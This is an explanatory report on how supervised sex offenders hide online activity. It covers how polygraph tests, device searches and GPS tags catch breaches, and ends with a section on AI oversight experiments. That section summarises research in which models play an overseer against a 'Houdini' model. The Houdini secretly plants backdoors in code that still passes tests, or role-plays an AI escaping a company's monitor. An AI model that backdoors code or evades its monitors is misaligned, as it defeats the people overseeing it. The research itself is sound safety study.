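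Others hid at least partly to relieve worry. Asked why they took precautions, 71% of 78 respondents agreed that it was to reduce their anxiety about getting caught, and 67% that it was to remain anonymous. Steel and colleagues conclude that people hid mainly to ease psychological strain, and compare this to the comfort homeowners get from fitting a door lock. The numbers don't support such a firm ranking, because the two answers differ by only three people, respondents could agree with several reasons, and anxiety about getting caught is hard to separate from a wish not to be caught.

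Still, the comparison with a door lock may explain why so many offenders stopped at simple measures. Clearing the browser history can reassure someone who is worried about a spouse, even though it may not defeat a forensic examination. One man disconnected the drive that held his images whenever he went out, because he was worried about a child finding them by accident, not about a police search.

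### Encryption without skill or effort

Hiding evidence now requires less skill. By the end of 2014 both iPhones and Android phones had encryption switched on by default, and some messaging services now encrypt conversations automatically. Many newer drives also erase deleted files more thoroughly without the owner doing anything. A person can therefore hide evidence from the police without trying to or knowing what encryption is.

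Automatic protection helps careless people most, because it works even when they would have forgotten to turn it on. It should therefore narrow the gap between skilled people and novices, at least for material stored on a phone.

Most of the concealment figures predate this change or exclude it. The 2022 survey counted only methods that people deliberately chose, and some of the convictions it covered were already ten years old. The rate of deliberate encryption might be no higher today than it was then, while far more of the evidence is encrypted.

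### What samples of convicted people leave out

Convicted samples under-represent the people who hid best, as Steel and colleagues acknowledge. Such samples can even make skilled people appear to hide less than unskilled people when they really hide more, as in this invented example:

| Invented groups | People | Share of them caught | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, hid | 600 | 2% | 12 |
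| Skilled, did not hide | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Unskilled, hid | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Unskilled, did not hide | 800 | 20% | 160 |

In the whole population, 60% of skilled people and 20% of unskilled people hide. Among those caught and convicted, 13% of skilled people and 16% of unskilled people do. A researcher who surveyed everyone in this second group and got honest answers would conclude that skill made almost no difference to whether people hide.

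Surveys of the general public avoid this problem. *Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders* (Salter, Whitten and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 4,900 men in Australia, Britain and the United States in late 2022. In each country, between 7% and 11% reported committing an online sexual offence against someone under 18. That is roughly 400 men in total, most of whom had probably never been convicted.

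Those men were more likely than others to use several privacy tools. In Australia and the United States, their odds of using any such tool were 2.2 to 4 times those of other men, after adjustment for age, education, income and location. Slightly under half of other men used one, which implies that roughly two thirds to three quarters of the offenders did. Among British men the difference was not significant.

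This is some evidence that offenders prefer private services and plan their offences, but it is not as clear as Salter and colleagues suggest. Their list of privacy tools included WhatsApp, which more than a third of the British men used, and they did not ask whether anyone used a tool to offend. They also did not measure technical skill. In the American sample, offenders were more likely to have a degree, but there was no significant difference of that kind in the other two countries.

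They also suggest that respectability helps offenders avoid detection. Men who reported committing offences were more likely to work with children in all three countries, and in the United States they were more likely to be married or living with a partner. A good reputation may protect an offender better than software does, because relatives and colleagues who trust him have no reason to look at his computer.

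Measurements of file-sharing networks also cover people the police have not caught, because researchers can observe a computer without knowing who owns it. Hurley and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of those sharing abuse images through file-sharing or chat networks used the main anonymity network to mask their location. This suggests that many people outside convicted samples also did not take a basic precaution, but the count would not have included people who had moved to better-hidden services.

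Direct comparisons of detected and undetected offenders are rare. *Variables Influencing the Case Prioritisation of Men Convicted of Internet Child Abuse* describes one by Neutze and colleagues, who found the two groups similar in many ways. The undetected men functioned better socially but had more trouble controlling their sexual behaviour. If they were also more impulsive in how they hid their offending, that impulsiveness had not led to their detection.

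The same article cites a 2004 anonymous survey in which 6.2% of respondents said the authorities had detected their use of abuse images. That figure can't be treated as a detection rate, because the respondents may have included people who had never used such images.

### Hiding before an arrest and evading supervision

Clearing the browser history, the most common precaution in the 2022 survey, does little to protect a person under supervision once monitoring software has sent a screenshot to a server. In Britain, clearing it may also be a breach, because some court orders forbid it.

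Supervised people have already been caught once, which may have taught them what gave them away. Low rates of concealment before arrest could therefore underestimate how hard the same people would try to hide their offending afterwards. But the threat of prison gives them a reason to stop offending instead of hiding it better, and the surveys cannot show which effect is stronger.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission tracked 1,093 people who left prison or began probation in 2015 after these offences. Within three years, 88 had failed to register as sex offenders, and police had arrested 47 for a new sex offence. These figures do not settle how offenders with more or less technical skill hide, because someone who registered on time and kept a hidden second phone would look compliant.

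The largest gap in this research concerns undisclosed phones. They appear repeatedly in accounts of people evading supervision, but the 2022 questionnaire did not include using a separate device in its list of precautions. Steel and colleagues' 2020 review mentions that some offenders may keep material on a cheap second phone and notes that existing studies had not measured this. A future survey could ask supervised people about their computer skills and any hidden devices, although those with a hidden phone would have good reason not to respond.

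## Polygraph tests and device searches as a check on what software missed

A second check is most useful when the trick that defeats the first check does not also defeat the second. Monitoring software misses a hidden phone, but its owner still has to lie about it in an interview with an officer and keep it out of sight during a home visit, and being good with computers helps little with either.

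British police and probation officers use polygraph tests as a second check. A polygraph measures breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions, and examiners treat a stronger reaction to an important question as a possible sign of lying. In the United States, Robert Ellis failed a polygraph test and then admitted that he had used unapproved devices every day.

### Undeclared devices in South Yorkshire

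South Yorkshire Police has two full-time polygraph officers. They test registered sex offenders who volunteer, or who accept a test as a condition of a caution, which lets them avoid prosecution. HMICFRS reports in *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse* that people tested have disclosed undeclared devices, contact with children, and hidden relationships and sexual contacts. These disclosures led to many investigations for breaches of Sexual Harm Prevention Orders, and to convictions. The inspectors thought the force would probably not have discovered the offending without the tests.

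The convictions show that at least some of the disclosures stood up to investigation. But the inspectors do not give the number of tests, devices or convictions, and they picked the force as an example of good practice. It is also hard to know what officers would have found eventually, since they may find a phone on the next visit that they missed on this one.

People can also refuse voluntary tests. *An Evaluation of Polygraph Testing by Police*, by Wood, Alleyne and colleagues, found that these tests often did not go ahead, and that some people dropped out after a result that suggested lying. Cumbria Police avoids this problem by asking courts to require an annual test as part of an order. Judges were reluctant at first, and the force wrote an explanation of polygraph testing for them.

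### The trials of polygraph testing

The first trial of compulsory testing in Britain began in the Midlands in 2009. *An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2014) compared 332 sex offenders released from prison into the trial areas with 303 released into areas of northern England without testing. The groups were similar in age, type of offence and assessed risk, but the researchers did not allocate people at random. Every three months they telephoned each offender's supervising officer and asked about new disclosures that affected risk, supervision or treatment.

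In the tested group, 76.5% made at least one such disclosure, compared with 51.2% of the comparison group. The averages were 2.60 and 1.25 disclosures per person. Tested people had spent longer in the community, which gave them more time to do things they might later disclose, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The extra disclosures came from the polygraph sessions, mostly from the interview before the test. In ordinary supervision meetings, the two groups disclosed about equally often. The comparison group had no equivalent session, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the polygraph from that of an extra interview with someone who asks direct questions. Gannon and colleagues believe the polygraph group would still have disclosed more if the comparison group had attended extra interviews, but they could not test this.

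Officers did not rate the tested group's disclosures as more serious. But 70 people in the tested group were sent back to prison, compared with 42 in the comparison group, and this difference is better evidence that the tests uncovered something important. Officers attributed 22 of the 70 recalls to the polygraph. Without those 22, the tested group's recall rate would have been 14.5%, close to the comparison group's 13.9%. However, the officers knew they were taking part in a trial, which may have made them quicker to act on a disclosure or to credit the polygraph.

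In an earlier British trial, which used volunteers, the odds of a disclosure were 14 times higher with testing, compared with 3.1 times higher in the Midlands trial. The earlier trial had no disclosure forms for about half of the people tested, and Gannon and colleagues consider their own figure more realistic. *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2012), the official report on the Midlands trial, estimated that each extra disclosure cost £556.

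Wood and colleagues later studied people under police supervision in Essex, Greater Manchester, Kent and South Yorkshire. They alternately assigned 557 people to testing or ordinary supervision, which should make the groups more comparable than those in the Midlands. In the tested group, 71.2% of people made at least one disclosure, just under three times the 25% in the comparison group. The researchers describe tested people as nearly six times more likely to disclose because they compare odds rather than percentages.

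In this study, 38 of the 285 people tested also disclosed that they had broken a court order or the registration rules, compared with 14 of 272 under ordinary supervision. If both groups broke the rules equally often, at least 13% of each was in breach, and at most about 39% of those in breach admitted it under ordinary supervision. The true share is probably lower, because some tested people will have lied to the examiner too. Officers also discover breaches that nobody admits, so this share is not a detection rate. The tested group also had almost three times as much contact with officers, which may account for some of the difference.

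The same researchers studied sex offenders who had applied to come off the register, most of whom officers had assessed as low-risk. None of the 28 who went through the ordinary process disclosed anything new that affected their risk, while 23 of the 54 who took a polygraph test did. A person can therefore be rated low-risk largely because nobody has asked them the right question under pressure.

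Compulsory testing spread across England and Wales in 2014. The UK government's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet*, updated in January 2024, reports more than 7,000 tests of people convicted of sexual offences, two thirds of which led to significant disclosures. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill Overview IA* (2025) reports that the Probation Service had carried out more than 9,000 tests by February 2025. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, and about half of the Midlands comparison group made a disclosure without a test. The ministry wanted to extend testing but put no monetary value on the benefits, citing a lack of evidence.

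More disclosures have not clearly led to less crime. Elvin, Little and colleagues (2021), in *Why polygraph testing does not consistently lead to reduced recidivism*, reviewed nine North American studies and concluded that no one had convincingly shown that testing reduces sexual reoffending. They note that testing, like intensive supervision, could deter some offences while exposing others, which would keep any benefit from showing in reconviction figures.

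### Why a weak lie detector can still produce admissions

Someone who believes the polygraph works has a reason to confess before it exposes them, whether or not it does. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council for the US government, found no evidence that interrogation with a real polygraph produces admissions more readily than interrogation with an inert machine that the person believes is one.

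The Council judged that tests about a specific incident can detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least in people who have not trained to beat them. A supervision test usually asks about anything a person may have done since the last test. That makes it more like routine employee screening, for which the Council expected lower accuracy.

In the polygraph studies the National Research Council analysed, the median accuracy index was 0.86. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Wood and colleagues report the middle range of these results, 0.81 to 0.91, as "81-91%" accuracy, but the index is not the percentage of people examiners classify correctly.

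A test with an index of 0.86 might flag 75% of liars and 20% of truthful people. Suppose an examiner tests 100 people, 40 of whom are hiding a breach. The examiner would flag 30 of the 40 and 12 truthful people. Of the 58 who passed, 10 would be hiding a breach.

The Council was mainly concerned with screening employees for spies, who are so rare that almost everyone who fails the test is innocent. That problem is smaller for sex offenders under supervision, because breaches are much more common among them. Misplaced trust in a pass is a bigger worry. Officers in the Midlands who found a test result useful most often said it gave them confidence that the person was keeping to the conditions. The Council warned that unjustified confidence in passes could lead officials to relax their other precautions.

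The objection most relevant to capability is that people can train to beat the test. According to the Council, people can consciously alter every signal that a polygraph measures, and there is enough research to worry that they can learn to do so successfully. The Council could not establish whether examiners would notice. The Justice Gap's *Former MoJ civil servant speaks out about Government plans* reports that Graham Towl, formerly the Ministry of Justice's chief psychologist, also objects that people can learn to lie effectively on the test.

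In the Midlands, the share of results that suggested lying fell from 28.6% on the first test to 18.2% on the second. Gannon and colleagues think people may have become more compliant. They considered whether people had learned to beat the test, but saw no rise in the inconclusive or invalid results they would expect from such attempts. This is evidence against clumsy attempts, but someone who had learned to beat the test well would pass.

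Supporters of the polygraph reply that officers use it to gather intelligence, not to prove guilt. British prosecutors cannot use the results in a criminal court against the person tested. Probation officers cannot send someone back to prison only for failing the test, but they can if the person admits a breach, refuses the test or tries to cheat.

In one case from the government's factsheet, a man convicted of sharing child abuse images was not allowed to have internet devices without approval. He told the polygraph examiner about a laptop that he said was his mother's and could not go online, and denied having any internet devices. His reaction suggested that he was lying, but he admitted nothing more. His probation officer then visited him with police, who had a search warrant. They found numerous phones, a laptop and several USB sticks containing illegal images, and he went back to prison.

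The search mattered more than the accuracy of the test, because the police could see the phones for themselves. The factsheet gives no figure for searches that found nothing after a failed test. The test is also less useful as a source of intelligence when people pass, since officers have no new lead to follow.

If people make admissions because they fear the polygraph, admissions should be hardest to get from those who know how weak the evidence for it is. The Council expected the weak evidence to make the polygraph less useful in the long run. People who can program don't necessarily know the polygraph research, but someone who studies how to evade monitoring software may well read about the polygraph too. Neither Gannon and colleagues nor Wood and colleagues report results by computer skill. In the Midlands, the effect of testing on disclosures did not vary significantly with the type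 of offence, but only 30 of the tested people had committed internet offences alone, and they were not necessarily skilled with computers.

### Estimating how many people both checks missed

An agency that uses two checks can estimate how many people in breach escaped both. Suppose that software and polygraph interviews cover the same people over the same period. If the interviews catch the same share of the people whom the software caught as they do of everyone in breach, then

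total in breach ≈ (found by software × found by interviews) ÷ found by both

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, return them to the water, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

In an invented example, the software identifies 30 people in breach and the interviews identify 20, with 10 people on both lists. The estimated total in breach is 30 × 20 ÷ 10, or 60. The agency has found 40 different people, so it has missed about 20. It can also estimate what share of people in breach each check catches. The interviews found 10 of the 30 people the software caught, or a third, and the software found 10 of the 20 people the interviews caught, or half.

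A single set of records cannot provide these detection rates. An estimate from two checks is too low if the same skilled people escape both, because they appear on neither list. The next table adds 30 skilled people in breach to the original 60.

| Invented groups | Actually in breach | Found by software | Found by interviews | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 unskilled people | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
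| The same 60 and 30 skilled people who escape both checks | 90 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| The same 60 and 30 skilled people who escape only the software | 90 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

In the second row, the agency still thinks it has missed 20 people, when it has missed 50. Nothing in its records would reveal the mistake. In the third row, the interviews catch a third of the skilled people and a third of the unskilled, so the estimate is correct even though the software catches no skilled people. For a correct estimate, the agency therefore needs only one check that works equally well on skilled and unskilled people, provided nothing else links the two checks.

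More generally, if *a* is a person's chance of being caught by the software and *b* is the chance of being caught in an interview, then

estimate ≈ true total × (average *a* × average *b*) ÷ average of (*a* × *b*)

If people who are good at escaping one check also tend to be good at escaping the other, more people will be on both lists than if the checks were independent, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate can also be too high. If the software mostly catches forbidden searches on approved laptops while the interviews mostly uncover hidden phones, few people will be on both lists. With 2 people on both lists instead of 10, the estimate would rise from 60 to 300.

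To use this method, agencies would have to start choosing whom to search without looking at the polygraph results. C's probation officer arranged a search because C had failed a test. That was sensible supervision, but if officers mainly search people who have already failed, the two lists will overlap more than they should and the estimate will be too low.

The British trials cannot supply the numbers either, because both Gannon et al. and Wood et al. counted only new information. Admitting to a phone that software had already exposed would not have counted as a disclosure, so the trials leave out people whom both checks caught. The National Research Council suggested that combining the polygraph with other screening methods might identify more security risks, but found no serious studies of such combinations.

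### Checks that fail for different reasons

A forensic search of a laptop can recover files that its monitoring software never captured, but a user skilled enough to hide something from one may be able to hide it from the other. Neither covers a phone that officers have not found. Technical skill is less help against interviews, home visits and conversations with relatives.

| Check | What can defeat it | Evidence of what it finds |
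|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | A hidden device, or the skill to defeat the software | Counts of alerts, but no known detection rate |
| Polygraph interview | Refusal, convincing lies or training | More disclosures than ordinary supervision in two British trials |
| Home visit | Keeping the device elsewhere, or advance warning | Individual cases, such as DeVoss's forgotten mouse |
| Forensic search | A hidden device, encryption or careful deletion | Individual cases, such as C's |
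| Relatives | Secrecy, or a relative's loyalty or fear | Individual accounts |

Only the polygraph interviews have been tested in trials with comparison groups, and those trials counted disclosures of many kinds, not hidden devices in particular. It is also hard to credit a discovery to one check. In C's case, the police found his phones in a search they made because of his polygraph result.

Cost and heavy caseloads limit how many checks a force can run. HMICFRS found that the costs of licensing, training and quality assurance deterred forces from using polygraph tests. It also recommended that the Home Office and police chiefs study whether all 43 forces should jointly buy equipment for examining devices.

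Checks with different weaknesses can still fail together if one officer runs them all. An officer who trusts a passed polygraph test may visit less often and look less carefully at the monitoring data, so an offender who lies and passes would also find the other checks easier to evade.

One remedy is to choose some people at random for an unannounced visit and device search, regardless of their polygraph results and monitoring data. Officers would sometimes find a hidden phone belonging to someone who had passed every other check. If they searched enough people, they could also estimate how often this happens, though they would still miss phones kept elsewhere.

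## GPS tags: a better-tested form of electronic supervision

Courts order people on bail, probation or parole to wear GPS tags, normally on the ankle. Officers usually learn within minutes that someone has cut off a tag, but they may not learn about a hidden phone for months. Researchers have also compared tagged people with similar untagged people, which nobody seems to have done properly for monitoring software.

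The older tags use a radio signal to detect whether the wearer is at home. GPS tags use satellites to track the wearer all day. In California they record a position every minute, according to the National Institute of Justice's *GPS Supervision in California* (2015). Officers can set zones that the wearer must stay in or avoid, and they receive an alert if the wearer leaves a required zone or enters a forbidden one.

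Most tags are easy to cut off, partly because a permanent one could interfere with medical equipment, as Caruso and Riccardi (2013) explain in *AP Impact*. Manufacturers accept that people can escape, and design the strap to send an alert when someone stretches or cuts it to try to ensure that nobody escapes unnoticed.

### Evidence that tags reduce offending

The most detailed evidence comes from California. *Monitoring High-Risk Sex Offenders With GPS Technology* (Gies, Gainey and colleagues, 2012) compared 258 high-risk sex offenders who wore GPS tags on parole with 258 who did not. All had left prison between January 2006 and March 2009, while the state was still introducing the tags. The researchers followed each person for a year.

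Because the tags were not assigned at random, the researchers used propensity score matching, which estimates from people's records how likely each was to get a tag, then compares tagged and untagged people with similar chances. The matched groups did not differ significantly on any of the characteristics used. But matching cannot account for anything missing from the records, such as an officer's private opinion of a parolee.

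During the year, 14.3% of the tagged group (about 37 people) and 26.4% of the untagged group (about 68) were arrested. The hazard of arrest, meaning the rate at which people not yet arrested were arrested, was more than twice as high in the untagged group. The hazard of a sex-related parole violation was nearly three times as high, and the hazard of a return to custody was about 38% higher.

This fall in recorded offending is fairly convincing, though such falls are often hard to interpret. Tags should make offences easier to detect, because police can check which tagged people were near a crime scene. If detection improved and arrests still fell, actual offending probably fell by even more.

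That reasoning is weaker for offences a tag cannot detect. Parole agents spent 44% of their time monitoring movements by GPS and 12% in the field, according to an internal estimate in the National Institute of Justice's *Individuals Convicted of a Sex Offense Who Are Monitored by GPS* (2013). They may therefore have had less time to look for hidden phones. The programme also limited agents' caseloads, which could account for some of the benefit. An earlier study found that people did no better than others once their tags came off.

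Bales, Mann and colleagues (2010) studied a much larger group in Florida in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring*. They compared 5,034 tagged people with 266,991 untagged people, using 122 characteristics to make the groups comparable, and found that tagging reduced the risk of failure by 31%. CrimeSolutions explains that failure meant having supervision revoked for any reason, so it covered broken rules as well as new crimes. The benefit was smaller for violent offenders.

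GPS tags led to only 6% fewer failures than radio tags. Most of the benefit of tagging therefore seems to come from checking whether people are at home, which takes far less information than tracking them all day.

Wearers and officers disagreed about whether tags made people less likely to abscond. Among the wearers interviewed, 85% said the tag made no difference to how likely they were to abscond, while 58% of officers thought it reduced the risk. The researchers recruited wearers at scheduled office visits, so they would have missed anyone who had already fled.

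The College of Policing's *Electronic tagging for sex offences* (2019) summarises a review of 33 studies of tagging. Twelve covered sex offenders, and the three that gave enough information to combine showed a statistically significant fall in reoffending when pooled. All three were American, and the College does not name them, so the California study may be among them. Across all kinds of offender, the evidence was mixed.

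### Why tagged people can have more recorded violations

California used the same tags on gang members, with different results. *Monitoring High-Risk Gang Offenders With GPS Technology* (Gies, Gainey and colleagues, 2013) compared 392 tagged parolees with 392 untagged ones over two years. The tagged group was 26% less likely to be re-arrested, but its odds of a technical violation were 36% higher, and more of its members went back to custody.

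The National Institute of Justice attributes the contrast largely to the programmes' different aims. The sex offender programme required treatment and tried to help people return to the community. The gang programme tried to remove people from the community by finding violations quickly and sending violators back to prison.

Jeffrey Bouffard and H. Daniel Butler studied four decades of probation records from a midwestern state and found that tagged people were significantly more likely to fail to complete supervision. NCJA's *Study probationers struggle with electronic monitoring violations* attributes this to many minor technical violations. Bouffard and Butler did not examine new crimes, so their findings do not contradict the fall in arrests in California. Their findings are harder to reconcile with those from Florida, where tagging reduced failures of much the same kind.

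| Group studied | Violations or failed supervision | New crimes |
|---|---|---|
| California sex offenders | Fewer among tagged people | Arrests: 14.3% tagged, 26.4% untagged |
| California gang members | More among tagged people | Re-arrest 26% less likely with a tag |
| Florida offenders | Risk of failure 31% lower with a tag | Included in the failure measure |
| Midwestern probationers | More failures among tagged people | Not studied |

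Like intensive supervision in Houston, tagging can expose more breaches and add rules to break, such as keeping the tag charged. In an invented example, 30% of untagged people break a curfew and officers catch 40% of them, while 20% of tagged people break it and officers catch 90%. Officers would therefore record violations by 12% of untagged people and 18% of tagged people, so tagging would appear to increase violations by half even though it had reduced them by a third.

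The response to a violation depends on the officer and the court. If a person comes home late, one officer might telephone them, while another might ask a judge to revoke their supervision. These differences could explain why Florida and the midwestern state got opposite results, although the tagged probationers may also have been riskier in ways the records did not capture.

A person's circumstances also affect whether they complete tagging. According to *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in San Francisco*, nearly 80% of people without stable housing failed to complete tagging before trial, compared with about 50% of those with housing. Someone with nowhere to charge a tag may fail without trying to evade supervision.

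### Lost signals and cut straps

*Examining GPS Monitoring Alerts Triggered By Sex Offenders* (Armstrong and Freeman, 2011) studied people on probation in Maricopa County, Arizona, who had to wear GPS tags under a new state law. The study covered 154 people, according to *Gaylene Armstrong*, a summary of the research by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Lost satellite signals caused many of the alerts, and officers spent a disproportionate amount of time on faulty ones.

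Genuine violations of area and time rules were relatively rare. Genuine violations more often involved tampering, such as cutting the strap, which also ended the monitoring. The tags may have deterred people from entering forbidden places while wearing them, but someone planning a serious breach may remove the tag first, leaving officers with a record of the tampering but not of what followed.

Other agencies have also received large numbers of alerts. Caruso and Riccardi obtained figures from 21 agencies, which logged 256,408 alarms for 26,343 people in April 2013, nearly ten per person. In Tennessee, auditors found that 68 people had generated 11,347 alerts in ten months, or about 17 per person per month. At that rate, an officer with the average tracking caseload of 40 would receive about 22 alerts a day. Officers had not cleared or confirmed 80% of the alerts in the audit.

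Agencies that filtered out alerts sometimes missed important ones. In Syracuse, New York, federal officers asked a monitoring company to contact them only about alerts lasting more than five minutes. They missed 46 alerts from David Renz in nine weeks, including the one he triggered by removing his tag. He then raped a ten-year-old girl and killed her mother.

Orange County, Florida, made the opposite choice and stopped all real-time notifications except those for attempts to remove the tag. A man awaiting trial then broke his curfew 53 times in one month without any response. Prosecutors said he shot three people during one of those outings, killing a man who was due to testify against him.

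Having staff screen alerts seems to work better than either rule. Bales and colleagues reported that Florida's statewide monitoring centre significantly reduced the number of alerts, leaving officers more time for supervision. California also moved to central screening in 2011, after tagged sex offenders generated 1.5 million alerts in two years. In 2023 GAO, the US government's auditor, found that the federal courts were still not tracking the causes of key alerts.

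False alerts may also help a technically skilled wearer, because deliberately blocking the signal could trigger the same alert as being in a basement. Armstrong and Freeman warn that frequent false alerts can make officers complacent about real violations. Their figures do not show whether anyone caused a signal loss on purpose.

### Alerts that nobody acts on in time

In May 2026, two murder defendants in Harris County, Texas, allegedly cut off their tags shortly before trial. Federal investigators said one defendant had reached Milan with forged travel documents. According to KPRC 2's *We can still do more* (2026), county commissioner Adrian Garcia argued that the cases showed tags could warn the authorities of a possible escape, which was a fair point because the tags had worked as intended.

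But the county's pretrial agency allowed itself 24 to 48 hours to tell the court about a tamper alert. The judge in the Milan case had asked the agency to report any problem immediately. Nobody was watching the alerts around the clock, and the agency would report a tag removed on a Friday the following Monday, according to Wallace, in *Harris County electronic monitoring program doesn't track defendants who become fugitives*. The agency monitored more than 10,000 people in 2024 but did not count how many became fugitives.

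With delays that long, better tags would achieve very little. If a tag sends an alert within a minute and the court hears about it a day later, halving the first delay saves at most 30 seconds, while halving the second saves 12 hours. The search can be slow too. During a manhunt, Harris County prosecutors must ask a judge to order private companies to hand over tracking records, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Second murder suspect this month vanishes*.

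The problem remained in October. *Another high-profile defendant accused of ditching GPS ankle monitor* (Wallace, 2026) reported on a man on bail for an alleged sexual assault. Four days later, Garcia announced that training for 24-hour monitoring had started, according to *New 24/7 monitoring going into effect for Harris County suspects* (Wallace, 2026). Constant monitoring should shorten the delay before someone reads an alert, but the county will still need officers to find the person.

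Another suspect never collected his tag. He had been wanted since July for failing to get one, according to DelasBour (2026), in *Suspect in Harris County deputy shooting missed required GPS monitor*, and was still free at the end of September, when he allegedly shot a sheriff's deputy. In Maricopa County, where Armstrong and Freeman had studied alerts, a murder suspect who cut off his tag was still missing four years later, Holden (2026) reports in *Who's Watching?*

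News reports concentrate on the worst failures. Garcia said prosecutors in Harris County had filed additional charges more than 200 times since 2023 because of tampering. That is few compared with the 10,000 people tagged in 2024 alone, but some people who tamper may not be charged.

Agencies can set deadlines for responding to tamper alerts. In Colorado in 2013, a parole officer took five days to check on a man after an alert. Authorities said the man had killed two people, including the head of the state's prison system, before officers issued a warrant. Colorado then required parole officers to respond within two hours.

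### What a tag cannot detect

An officer can tell from a GPS tag that the wearer has left home or cut the strap, even without understanding what the wearer is planning. A wearer who knows more about computers than the officer therefore gains little advantage, unless they can use that knowledge to defeat the strap or the signal.

However, a tag records only location. If Arion Kurtaj had worn one while he was breaking into Rockstar Games from his hotel room, it would have shown him where the police had sent him. Police can compare GPS records with the time and place of a burglary, but those records do not help with an attack on a company's network from an approved address.

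Makers of monitoring software can also design it to reveal tampering. A program could contact a server at regular intervals, and the server could alert an officer if the contact stopped. This would produce false alerts when people switched off their laptops or lost their internet connection, as GPS tags do when people go underground. Unlike a tag, the program would not stay with a person who switched to a second phone.

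None of these studies reports results by the wearer's technical skill. Gies and colleagues looked for differences by type of offender and risk level and found none. Researchers could do the same for skill if agencies recorded it. Tamper alerts might be a better measure than arrests, since cutting a strap should trigger an alert no matter who cuts it. But the results would miss anyone skilled enough to remove a tag without triggering an alert.

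## Experiments in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones

The studies of GPS tags and monitoring software did not compare people by technical skill, but AI researchers can compare systems by capability. They choose one system to oversee a more capable one, run the same test many times, and then change the capability gap. They usually also know which answers are wrong or which programs contain a trap, so they can count what the overseer missed.

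### Weak teachers and weak judges

In early experiments published in 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on answers from weaker models, including the mistakes. The strong models sometimes became more accurate than the weaker ones, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. One explanation is that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the weak model's answers mainly show it which task to do. The result was encouraging, but the strong models in these experiments were not trying to hide anything.

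Other researchers studied weak judges using two methods. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In consultancy, a single strong model argues to the judge for an answer the experimenters assigned, which is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. This is fairly direct evidence that oversight can weaken as the overseen party grows more capable.

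Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with weak language models and compared debate and consultancy across many tasks. They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and more elaborate methods did not reliably beat this one. A strong model usually picks the right answer, so a judge that always agrees with it will usually be right too, but will catch none of its mistakes.

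### Elo ratings and the 9.1% baseline

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability of each side. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They tried many pairings of 14 language models and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

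From these results they gave every model two Elo ratings, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1, and the Guard's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9.1%. The Guard's chance is about 24% if the Houdini leads by 200 points and about 1% if it leads by 800. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess, so a 400-point gap isn't a special threshold.

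These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They consider this an imperfect measure, partly because a model may win votes by suiting people's tastes.

The 9.1% baseline applies to a 400-point gap in game ratings. A 400-point gap in general ratings may produce a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game, and most of the study is about how general ratings translate into game ratings.

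### Two plateaus

Engels and colleagues expected general ability to help only within a certain range. The average toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly brighter toddler would lose every game too. At the other end, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and making one of them cleverer changes nothing. Between these plateaus, they assumed that skill at the game rises in a straight line:

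- game rating = *E*₁, if general ability *g* is at or below a lower threshold *g*₁
- game rating = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and an upper threshold *g*₂
- game rating = *E*₂, if *g* is at or above *g*₂

The slope *α* is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general ability. At a slope of 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general ability has 50 more game points.

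They first tried this on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Anyone who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can always reach 21 first. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the models had found this strategy. Some of the weaker models fitted the curve less well.

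The upper plateau favors overseers, because a more capable opponent gains no advantage over a Guard that already plays perfectly. Checking whether a phone is on a list of approved devices is close to a task that an overseer can do perfectly.

### The four oversight games

In the game Mafia, five villagers, the Guards, play against one hidden Mafia player, the Houdini. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss who the Mafia player might be and vote someone out. Models with more general ability played both roles better, but general ability improved detection by villagers more than deception by the Mafia player.

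In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds and a judge, the Guard, picks a winner. More able judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat as the debaters grew more capable. A stronger model argues better for both the true answer and the false one, so the gains largely cancel out. There were four sets of only 20 questions each, and on one of them more able judges did hardly any better.

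In Backdoor Code, the Houdini secretly changes a working program so that it gives a wrong result for one chosen input. The Houdini succeeds only if the program still passes its ordinary tests, the hidden fault works, and the Guard doesn't flag it. In this game, Houdinis improved much more with general ability than Guards did.

Wargames is a role-play in which one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped. More capable models did better as the monitor but not as the escaping AI.

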